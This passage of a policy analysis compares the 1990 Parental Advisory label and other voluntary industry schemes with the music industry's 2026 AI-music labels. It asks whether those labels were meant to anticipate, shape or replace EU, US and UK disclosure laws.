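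GovInfo's *Sound Recording and Reproducing*, an index to the 1990 Congressional Record, lists House remarks on 10 May about a concurrent resolution for a uniform labelling system. Concurrent resolutions like this one express Congress's opinion but don't become law. The index also lists a bill on digital audio tape recorders, so Congress was dealing with labels and home recording at the same time, as it had in 1985.

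After the industry adopted its voluntary label, several states still tried to regulate the sale of "stickered" albums to minors, but courts held those laws unconstitutional, according to the reference entry *Parents Music Resource Center*. Because the laws used the industry's sticker to decide which records they covered, a record company that labelled an album honestly could expose it to a sales restriction that an unlabelled album escaped.

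Warning labels affected sales even without a law. Chains such as Wal-Mart stopped carrying labelled records, according to Michigan Public's *Tipper Gore, Twisted Sister and the fight to put warning labels on music* (2025). But the label helped some recordings sell more copies, according to the reference entry, so its effect depended on the record and the shop.

### What happened when teenagers tried to buy the records

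The best evidence on how the label worked in shops comes from the FTC, which in 2000 began sending 13- to 16-year-olds without a parent to buy labelled music. In 2003, for example, they visited 899 theatres and stores in 39 states, according to the FTC.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The figures up to 2006 come from a 2007 FTC summary, and the later figures come from its announcements of individual surveys. FTC (2008) reported only that "roughly half" of shoppers could buy labelled CDs that year, but its figures for individual retailers add up to about 138 sales in 245 attempts, or 56%.

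| Survey | CDs with the Parental Advisory label | Tickets to R-rated films | M-rated video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | 85% |
| 2001 | 90% | 48% | 78% |
| 2003 | 83% | 36% | 69% |
| 2006 | 76% | 39% | 42% |
| 2008 | about 56% | 35% | 20% |
| 2009 | 72% | 28% | 20% |
| November 2010 to January 2011 | 64% | about 33% | 13% |
| April to June 2012 | 47% | 24% | 13% |

A decade after the standard label appeared, a teenager could nearly always buy a labelled record. The FTC's 2012 survey was the first in which music shops refused more than half of the teenage shoppers. Progress was uneven, and the share of teenagers who were able to buy a labelled record rose by 16 percentage points between 2008 and 2009.

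Stores at first sold M-rated video games to minors about as often as they sold them labelled music, but they improved much faster on games. One likely reason is that an M rating means a game may be suitable for people aged 17 and over, while the Parental Advisory label gives no age, so a cashier could sell a labelled CD to a 14-year-old without contradicting the label. In the survey of 2010 to 2011, the FTC's shoppers bought M-rated games in 8% of attempts at Target but labelled CDs in 77%. Target's staff could evidently check ages, so the difference probably came from the store's rules for each product.

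These surveys measure sales to children, which is only one test of the label. It was originally meant to inform parents, who could use it at home even if no shop ever refused a sale. Record companies also became better at displaying it. In 2007, the FTC found that the film, music and games industries generally followed their own rules on showing ratings and labels, a clear improvement on the PMRC's count for 1986 to 1990.

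The label still gave parents little information. In 2007 the FTC recommended that record companies explain on packaging and in advertisements why a recording had received the label. The FTC also found that advertisements for labelled music routinely ran on cable programmes and websites where teenagers made up at least 40% of the audience. The industry had no specific rule against this, because its label was not based on age.

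The label had helped the industry avoid compulsory labelling, but politicians kept returning to the subject of explicit music. In 2001 the FTC reported that film and games companies had made some progress in reducing the marketing of violent products to minors, but that the music industry had changed nothing, according to HITS Daily Double's *FTC Slaps Music on the Wrist*. Hilary Rosen, then the RIAA's president, replied that 75% of parents supported the labelling programme. In July she defended it before another Senate committee, saying in *Statement of Hilary Rosen* (2001) that she had listened to "the blame game on this subject for fifteen years".

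### When does it pay to act before a law?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of why an industry would restrain itself when threatened with a law. In the model, campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect the law to give them enough beyond what they already have. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving people enough of what they want that the rest is no longer worth the effort.

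Here the industry makes its opponents better off, whereas in the usual economic account a company keeps a competitor out of its market by making the competitor worse off if it enters. A standard sticker on records gave parents' groups less than Dixon's bill would have, but enough for the PTA and the PMRC to join the industry in promoting the sticker.

A simplified version of the industry's decision looks like this. A voluntary scheme pays if

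*cost of the scheme < fall in the probability of a law × cost of the law to the industry*

Suppose a labelling law would cost record companies $100 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost sales, and a voluntary label would reduce the chance of it passing from 40% to 15%. That 25-point reduction is worth $25 million to the industry on average. If the label costs $10 million, the industry gains $15 million on average. It would not adopt a label that cost $30 million, even though the law would cost much more.

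The likelihood of a law matters as much as the cost of the label. If a law that would cost the industry $100 million had only a 5% chance of passing, a label that removed the risk completely would be worth $5 million, and the industry would not spend $10 million on it. This may help explain why companies labelled so few of the records on the PMRC's list after 1985, when the immediate pressure had passed, but accepted a standard label once 18 states were debating bills.

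The calculation treats the industry as one decision-maker, but each company has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose ten equal companies share the $10 million cost. A company that stays out saves $1 million. If its absence raises the chance of a law by one percentage point, its own expected loss rises by only $100,000, because it would bear a tenth of the law's cost. Every company can reason this way, and if enough of them do, the scheme fails. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this free-riding as one of the main difficulties, because the whole industry often bears the cost of one company's failure.

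Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that firms responded by reducing their releases. This measure is indirect, because people who join conservation groups may also complain to companies or buy from cleaner ones, so some firms could have cut their releases without expecting a law.

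Companies can have reasons to volunteer other than a legal threat, such as saving money. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the possibility that reducing pollution also reduces waste and therefore costs.

### A voluntary scheme without penalties

The chemical industry provides one of the most thorough tests of what companies do after joining a voluntary scheme. Its American trade association created one, Responsible Care, in 1989, after public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company.

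The scheme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Companies had to work on reducing pollution but could choose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic releases that facilities had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business, and checked whether members of the scheme improved faster than other firms.

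In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between individual firms or facilities, found no significant difference. It could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence that the scheme did nothing. Neither analysis found any sign that the scheme had helped its members improve.

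Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme without penalties can act as a "smoke screen", because poor performers gain the same good name as everyone else. The public then finds it harder to tell which companies are making an effort.

There are reasons to be cautious about the study's findings. Members might have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The study measured toxic releases and did not cover other outcomes such as safety at work. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the scheme drew attention to them.

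The trade association later changed the scheme. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

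### What makes members comply?

King and Lenox contrast the chemical scheme with a nuclear power industry scheme that an earlier study had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also relied on cooperation among its members, but it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which King and Lenox describe with a borrowed phrase as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

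The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, which would make cooperation easier anyway. One success and one failure are not enough to tell how much of the difference came from the regulator. In the Tuck School of Business article, King concludes more generally that effective schemes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. They also need clear, impartial compliance checks, which successful schemes often leave to third parties.

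A credible threat can therefore persuade an industry to announce a labelling scheme, as the state bills probably did in 1990, and can also make members carry it out. For members to comply, the threat has to continue and somebody has to check who is complying. The PMRC tried to do this by counting unlabelled albums. The FTC later checked retailers more systematically and published their names beside their results. Sales of labelled music to teenagers fell over those years, although the FTC's surveys do not show whether the publicity caused the fall.

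The July 2026 labels resemble Responsible Care in its early years more than the nuclear scheme, because they rely on self-declaration, with no outside auditor or penalties. ARIA's chart rules do add penalties, but ARIA is a trade association. King and Lenox argue that "informed outsiders" should handle enforcement, because trade associations face legal and practical limits in punishing their own members.

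### Where the comparison with AI labels breaks down

The Parental Advisory label concerns a song's lyrics, while the AI labels concern how the recording was made. AI labels should be less controversial in simple cases, because whether software produced a vocal is usually a matter of fact, while whether lyrics are explicit is a matter of opinion. But AI labels are also harder to check. The PMRC could find unlabelled explicit albums by listening to them or reading the lyrics, but a campaign group could not reliably find unlabelled AI songs by listening, since most people cannot tell them from human ones.

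In April 1990 the industry was trying to stop bills from becoming law. By July 2026 the EU and California had already enacted their laws, so a voluntary label could no longer prevent them. In the simplified model, the benefit of avoiding those laws was therefore zero. The industry could still gain by making compliance cheaper, by influencing how authorities applied the laws, or by discouraging further ones, such as a duty on streaming services to label every AI song. The events of 1990 are a guide only to the last of these.

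In 1990 record companies also risked losing space in shops by putting warnings on their own albums. Many of the songs that qualify for "AI-Generated", however, come from people unconnected to the companies behind the label, who compete with them for streaming royalties. The AI labels are therefore weaker evidence of a response to legal pressure than the 1990 agreement was, although many record companies will also release "AI-Assisted" recordings of their own.

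Record companies also had more control over the earlier label. They could print it on the album cover, so any shop that stocked the album also displayed the warning. An AI declaration reaches listeners only if a streaming service shows it.

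## Were the labels meant to anticipate, shape or replace legal rules?

The public record suggests that the eight organisations behind the labels wanted to prepare for or influence disclosure mandates more than avoid them. Three of the eight have supported compulsory labels on some AI-made works. The best evidence to the contrary is that IMPALA, the European association of independent record companies, wants the industry's own reforms to "keep regulation to a minimum".

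The organisations have not published their internal discussions, so outsiders can only compare their conduct with what each aim would probably lead them to do.

| | Anticipate the law | Shape the law | Replace the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Borrow legal definitions | Offer definitions that lawmakers could copy | Present voluntary labels as sufficient |
| Timing | Early enough for members to be ready | Before officials finish their texts | Before legislators vote |
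| Lobbying | Ask for clear, workable rules | Ask for a particular definition | Oppose mandates or ask for delay |
| Later conduct | Build the metadata that compliance needs | Put the definitions into other rules | Cite the labels as a reason not to legislate |

A group that cared only about royalties might do several of the same things. Evidence helps distinguish the aims only if it would be surprising under one of them.

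### Does the announcement read like preparation for a law?

IFPI and its partners wrote that the labels support "compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions" and that the system will evolve "as technology and requirements change". Both phrases imply that legal rules exist and will keep changing. The eight organisations did not tell governments that voluntary labels were enough, which they probably would have done if they had hoped to make such rules unnecessary.

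But they also didn't name a law or explain how an icon would help anyone obey one. The metadata behind the icons could be more useful. The European Commission expects a musician who releases a deep fake to take proportionate steps to get a notice to listeners, and a metadata field that every distributor and streaming service recognised would make this easier. But if the field held only the two July categories, a service could not tell from it that a song imitates a real singer.

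The definitions fit less well with the idea that the industry was preparing for legal rules, because the EU had already published categories that it could have borrowed. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026), the Code came with free icons for deep fakes, for content generated entirely by AI and for content that AI has partly altered. A month later the industry published two icons of its own, with different definitions. If software sings over a human band, for example, the Code's icon for partly altered content would fit better than the one for entirely generated content, because AI did not make the whole recording. The industry would label the same recording "AI-Generated". A record company that used both systems in Europe could therefore show listeners two labels that seem to disagree.

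A trade body concerned mainly with compliance could have adopted the Code's categories, or published a guide matching them to its own. The organisations may have had good reasons not to adopt them, since they wanted labels for worldwide use and "partly altered" does not show fans whether a person sang. Those reasons could explain why they wrote a definition specifically for music, but so could a hope that lawmakers would copy it.

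### Thirty days after the Code

The EU had been consulting on its rules for months before the industry's announcement. The Commission held a public consultation in September 2025, and drafts of the Code followed in December and March (Slaughter and May, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | The Commission opens a consultation on its draft Guidelines |
| 3 June | The consultation closes |
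| 10 June | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 24 June | US senators introduce the AI Labeling Act |
| 10 July | The music industry announces its labels |
| 20 July | The Commission approves the content of the Guidelines |
| 30 July | IFPI issues its principles on AI and music charts |
| 2 August | Most of the EU's transparency duties begin to apply |

The industry's announcement was a poor way to change either EU document, because it came a month too late to influence the Code and 37 days after the consultation on the Guidelines closed. Industry members could have argued for the same definitions earlier or in private. The announcement may still affect how the law works, since authorities and courts will be interpreting Article 50 for years.

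On 10 July, 23 days before Article 50 began to apply, the organisations had set neither a start date nor a metadata format for the labels. A record company that had to label a deep fake on 2 August therefore could not rely on the new system.

The AI Labeling Act is unlikely to be the reason the eight organisations started work on the labels. Senators introduced the bill only 16 days before the announcement, and the organisations, some of them international, probably could not have agreed on definitions and designed icons in that time. The bill might still have affected when they announced the labels.

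There were also so many legal events that almost any date would have looked significant. The table contains six, excluding the industry's own two announcements. Every day between 8 May and 2 August was within 13 days of at least one of these legal events.

Another explanation is commercial. Music Business Worldwide reported that Apple, Spotify and TIDAL had each introduced or announced their own measures for AI music by the end of June. Record companies therefore faced different questions from each service. IFPI described the labels as a "harmonized" approach that built on other companies' work. A common standard would have been useful to record companies whatever lawmakers did.

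### What have they asked lawmakers for?

The lobbying record is better evidence, because an industry trying to replace a law would normally argue against it. In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked whether the law should require labels on AI-generated material. A2IM and RIAA (2023) replied that labels should appear on works generated purely with AI and on works substantially modified with AI to imitate an artist without permission. They suggested watermarks, metadata and a notice that people could see or hear.

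The duty would fall first on the AI developer and deployer, and the person who wrote the prompt would share it. Online services would have to make the label easy to find and could not damage it. A2IM and RIAA thought the penalties should follow the rules on fraud or unfair trade practices.

This was much tougher than the scheme the same two bodies announced in 2026, which has no penalties and cannot bind AI companies or streaming services. The Human Artistry Campaign had asked for even more information. Its principles, which A2IM and RIAA quoted, called for labels on AI-only content to describe "all inputs and methodology used to create it", but the July icons describe neither.

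A2IM and RIAA saw a role for voluntary standards. In a footnote, they compared AI labels with online influencers' disclosure of paid reviews, where industry best practices are "backstopped by enforcement". Under that model, an industry writes the standard and a government punishes deception, so a trade body can announce a voluntary label and still want a law behind it.

Universal Music took a similar position that year. Its general counsel wrote in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston* (Harleston, 2023) that Congress should "require labeling of works substantially generated by AI". He also counted the labelling duties in the EU's draft AI Act among its helpful proposals.

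These statements are three years old, and trade bodies' positions can change. In 2023, A2IM and RIAA wanted a federal right in a person's voice and likeness that would not override similar state rights. The RIAA has since endorsed a version of the NO FAKES Act that would override future state laws on digital replicas, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The RIAA might also have become less keen on compulsory labels without announcing it.

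### Who supported the 2026 bill?

*Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists fifteen organisations that endorsed the AI Labeling Act. SAG-AFTRA is the only one of the eight July signatories on the list. It backed a binding law and a voluntary scheme within about two weeks, which suggests it did not see the scheme as a substitute for legislation.

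The RIAA's absence from the list is harder to interpret. It might have stayed silent because it hoped voluntary labels would make the bill unnecessary, because the sponsors did not ask for its support, or because it disliked one part of the bill. For example, the AI Labeling Act might require an audible announcement inside songs, which record companies could oppose while supporting labels in general.

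In the United States, the RIAA seems to have cared more about permission and payment than about labels. Its *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) celebrates a committee vote on that bill on 18 June, six days before senators introduced the labelling bill. The RIAA's chief executive had testified about deepfakes in May 2025 (*Statement of Mitch Glazier*, 2025). In March 2025, the RIAA led ten music industry leaders in asking the Trump administration to encourage licensing for AI training, require human authorship for copyright, and improve recordkeeping and transparency (RIAA, 2025).

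IFPI's *Coalition of EU creators and rightsholders raises serious concerns* records that IFPI joined other groups in rejecting a draft of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI companies, because the draft did not properly protect authors, performers and other rights holders. This shows that IFPI is willing to oppose a code it considers too weak when the code applies to others. It does not tell us what IFPI thinks of Article 50, because the dispute was not about labelling songs.

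### British calls for a mandate

The United Kingdom has no legal duty to label AI-generated content, and the music industry's trade bodies have asked for a law there instead of leaving labelling voluntary. *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026), published in May by the BPI, which represents British record companies, recommends that the government mandate the labelling of AI-generated content. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the BPI wanted ministers to focus on labelling and transparency instead of making what it considered unnecessary changes to copyright law.

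In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, UK Music, an umbrella body for the British music industry, calls for a legal requirement to label wholly AI-generated content. It complains that a government taskforce seems to be looking only at "best practice".

Neither body signed the July announcement, so their views are only indirect evidence of what the eight signatories wanted. But those views make it less likely that record companies in general see compulsory labels as a threat.

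### A request to treat assisted music differently

Music publishers, who manage songs rather than recordings, made the clearest attempt to put the industry's distinction into an official text. On 3 June, the last day of the consultation on the Guidelines, their international trade body IMPF (2026) asked the Commission to separate content that is "wholly or primarily AI-generated" from content whose makers used AI only in a limited, assistive way. Five weeks later the eight organisations drew almost the same distinction, using "primary portion" instead of "primarily".

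IMPF did not sign the July announcement. The similarity may come from shared discussions, or this may just be the obvious way to describe the difference. On marking, the Commission does not seem to have accepted the request, because its final Guidelines still require AI companies to mark mixed content.

IMPF wanted compulsory watermarks in audio, and it objected to AI companies using cost as an excuse for not marking their output. It also asked for detection tools that could check many songs at once and work with the industry's standard codes for recordings and compositions. It was not asking for a weaker law overall, and it seems to have accepted that there would be a law and tried to shape it.

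The table compares the legal requirements that each organisation supported.

| Organisation | Year | What the law should cover | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2IM and RIAA | 2023 | Purely AI-generated works and unauthorised imitations | AI companies, users and online services |
| Universal | 2023 | Works substantially generated by AI | Not specified |
| BPI | 2026 | AI-generated content | Not specified |
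| SAG-AFTRA, through the AI Labeling Act | 2026 | Content that AI created or substantially modified and that could pass for human work | AI companies and large platforms |
| UK Music | 2026 | Wholly AI-generated content | Not specified |
| IMPF | 2026 | AI-generated content, with different treatment for limited assistance | AI companies and platforms |

None of them specifically asked for a law requiring record companies to label songs with a few AI-generated backing parts. The industry seems comfortable with compulsory labels for music made mostly by AI, and prefers to decide for itself about the rest.

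### IMPALA's case for less regulation

IMPALA's *One billion subscribers and counting* (2026) is the strongest evidence that a signatory hoped to avoid regulation. IMPALA published this plan for the digital music market in June, apparently on the 29th or 30th, less than two weeks before the labels. IMPALA wrote in a footnote that TIDAL had "just announced" its decision on royalties, and TIDAL made that announcement on 29 June.

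IMPALA warns of growing calls for "more regulation" and urges the music industry to improve its own practices "so we can take the lead". One of its five priorities is a labelling system that shows where music came from. IMPALA writes that carrying out the plan would "keep regulation to a minimum". When the eight organisations announced their labels, IMPALA welcomed them as a first step towards the system it had proposed.

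However, IMPALA was probably worried about regulation other than a labelling mandate. Its examples include quotas for European music, taxes on streaming, compulsory payment schemes for AI and new rights to payment, and it does not mention Article 50 as a threat. In another footnote, IMPALA calls proper regulation that respects copyright "essential" and explains that the plan deals only with industry practice.

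IMPALA therefore seems to want the music industry to show that it can reform itself, partly through labels, so that governments have less reason to impose quotas or taxes. This is a form of replacement, but of quotas or taxes rather than disclosure rules. It is also the view of just one of the eight organisations. WIN linked the labels to its own AI principles and did not mention regulation.

### Who gains from having two labels?

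Record companies have a financial interest in labels on other people's AI music. IMPALA's plan proposes that services block songs made with unlicensed AI tools and keep songs from licensed tools in separate spaces, outside the royalty pool and the recommendation system. Services could not do this consistently without an agreed definition. When IMPALA (2026) supported IFPI's new chart rules on 30 July, it called the agreement on labels and definitions "foundational".

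The immediate gain for other artists would be modest. Suppose a service has $10 million to divide, and AI tracks account for 2% of streams, the middle of Deezer's range. Those tracks would earn $200,000. If 85% of their streams were fraudulent and the service already withheld that money, other artists could gain only about $30,000. The industry may be more worried about what happens if AI's share of streams grows.

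Record companies also need to protect their own use of AI. With only one "AI" label, a hit with generated strings would be labeled the same way as a song made from a prompt. It might lose its place in the charts and, if services followed IMPALA's plan, its royalties too. A separate "AI-Assisted" label avoids that problem. Its definition also reflects well on the recording, which must express "human creativity", and the supplier decides whether the label applies.

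There may also be two labels simply because the two kinds of music are different. Other groups with different interests, including the independent experts who wrote the EU's Code, have drawn similar distinctions. According to Bird & Bird's *Sound check*, Spotify opposes sorting every song into "AI" or "not AI" because artists often use AI for only part of a production. It also worries that labels could unfairly harm those artists. A single label would tell listeners less and might discourage honest disclosure.

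The rule on vocals is also evidence against the view that the definitions purely serve record companies' interests. Under the July definitions, a record with an AI lead vocal is "AI-Generated" even if a human band plays every instrument. Warner and BMG have helped Suno develop licensed models, so this rule could apply to their own releases. Companies that wanted the most freedom would have classed such a record as "AI-Assisted". SAG-AFTRA, whose members include singers, had an obvious reason to want the stricter rule.

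The exclusion of lyrics and composition also has two plausible explanations. One is that it lets a record company release an AI-written song without an AI label if people perform it. The other is that the organisations started with what their members control, since recordings and compositions usually have different owners and most of the eight organisations represent record companies or performers.

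Self-interest therefore explains who applies the labels better than it explains why there are two. The organisations could have published examples of borderline cases or invited an outsider to settle disputes, but on 10 July they left these decisions to suppliers. That favours companies that want the milder label, but it may also be because the organisations announced the labels before the details were ready.

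### What the industry did next

The industry first made major use of the definitions in music charts. IFPI issued its chart principles 20 days after announcing the labels, and ARIA turned the definitions into detailed eligibility rules in August. This fits the prediction that an industry trying to shape legal rules would put its definitions into other systems, although the chart rules are private and affect sales and prestige.

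It fits a commercial motive at least as well. The chart principles would make sense even without Article 50, because record companies do not want their artists to compete with synthetic ones for chart positions. The principles also refer to any applicable law on disclosure, so IFPI did not treat its own labels as a replacement for legislation.

Not all national associations have followed the labels with calls for a mandate. ARIA welcomed the labels on 10 July as a "proactive" step but did not ask for one. Acting before the law requires it could be a way to prepare for a mandate or to avoid one, and ARIA's statement does not make clear which it meant.

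### Could the labels delay a law anyway?

A scheme can discourage legislation even if its creators wanted a law. This is most likely in the United Kingdom, because the government has not decided whether to regulate and already leans towards voluntary measures.

In March 2026 the UK government announced a taskforce to propose best practice for labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in the autumn, according to a statement published by UK Parliament. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of a government report from the same month says that many services already included labelling technology. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* concludes that the government preferred industry tools and standards to immediate legislation.

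A House of Lords committee had recommended common standards for labelling and asked the government to consider putting a requirement into law, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. The government responded with its taskforce, which was less than the committee had wanted.

All of this happened before July, so the industry labels did not cause the government's caution. But they are the kind of industry standard the government said it preferred. The taskforce could recommend them as best practice, and ministers could then decide that no law was needed. In that case, the labels would have replaced a mandate that the BPI and UK Music had asked for.

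The labels could also help to produce a law. The government said that best practice might inform future legislation, and an existing definition of "AI-Generated" would save officials some work. If Parliament used that definition in a legal duty, the industry would have shaped the law, whether or not the eight organisations intended to.

There is no sign yet that the labels have shaped or replaced legal rules. On 13 October the chair of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee wrote to ask a minister what progress the government had made in setting up the taskforce, and whether it still expected to publish the interim report in the autumn. The letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), gave the minister until 30 October to reply and did not mention the industry labels. No minister or legislator in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to have publicly cited the labels as a reason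 for or against a mandate.

A minister would find it hard to cite the voluntary labels as a reason to delay legislation, since no major streaming service appears to show them. Legislators can also treat rules elsewhere as a reason to act. When Senator Warner introduced the AI Labeling Act, he pointed to the labelling rules that other jurisdictions were adopting and said it was time for the United States "to catch up".
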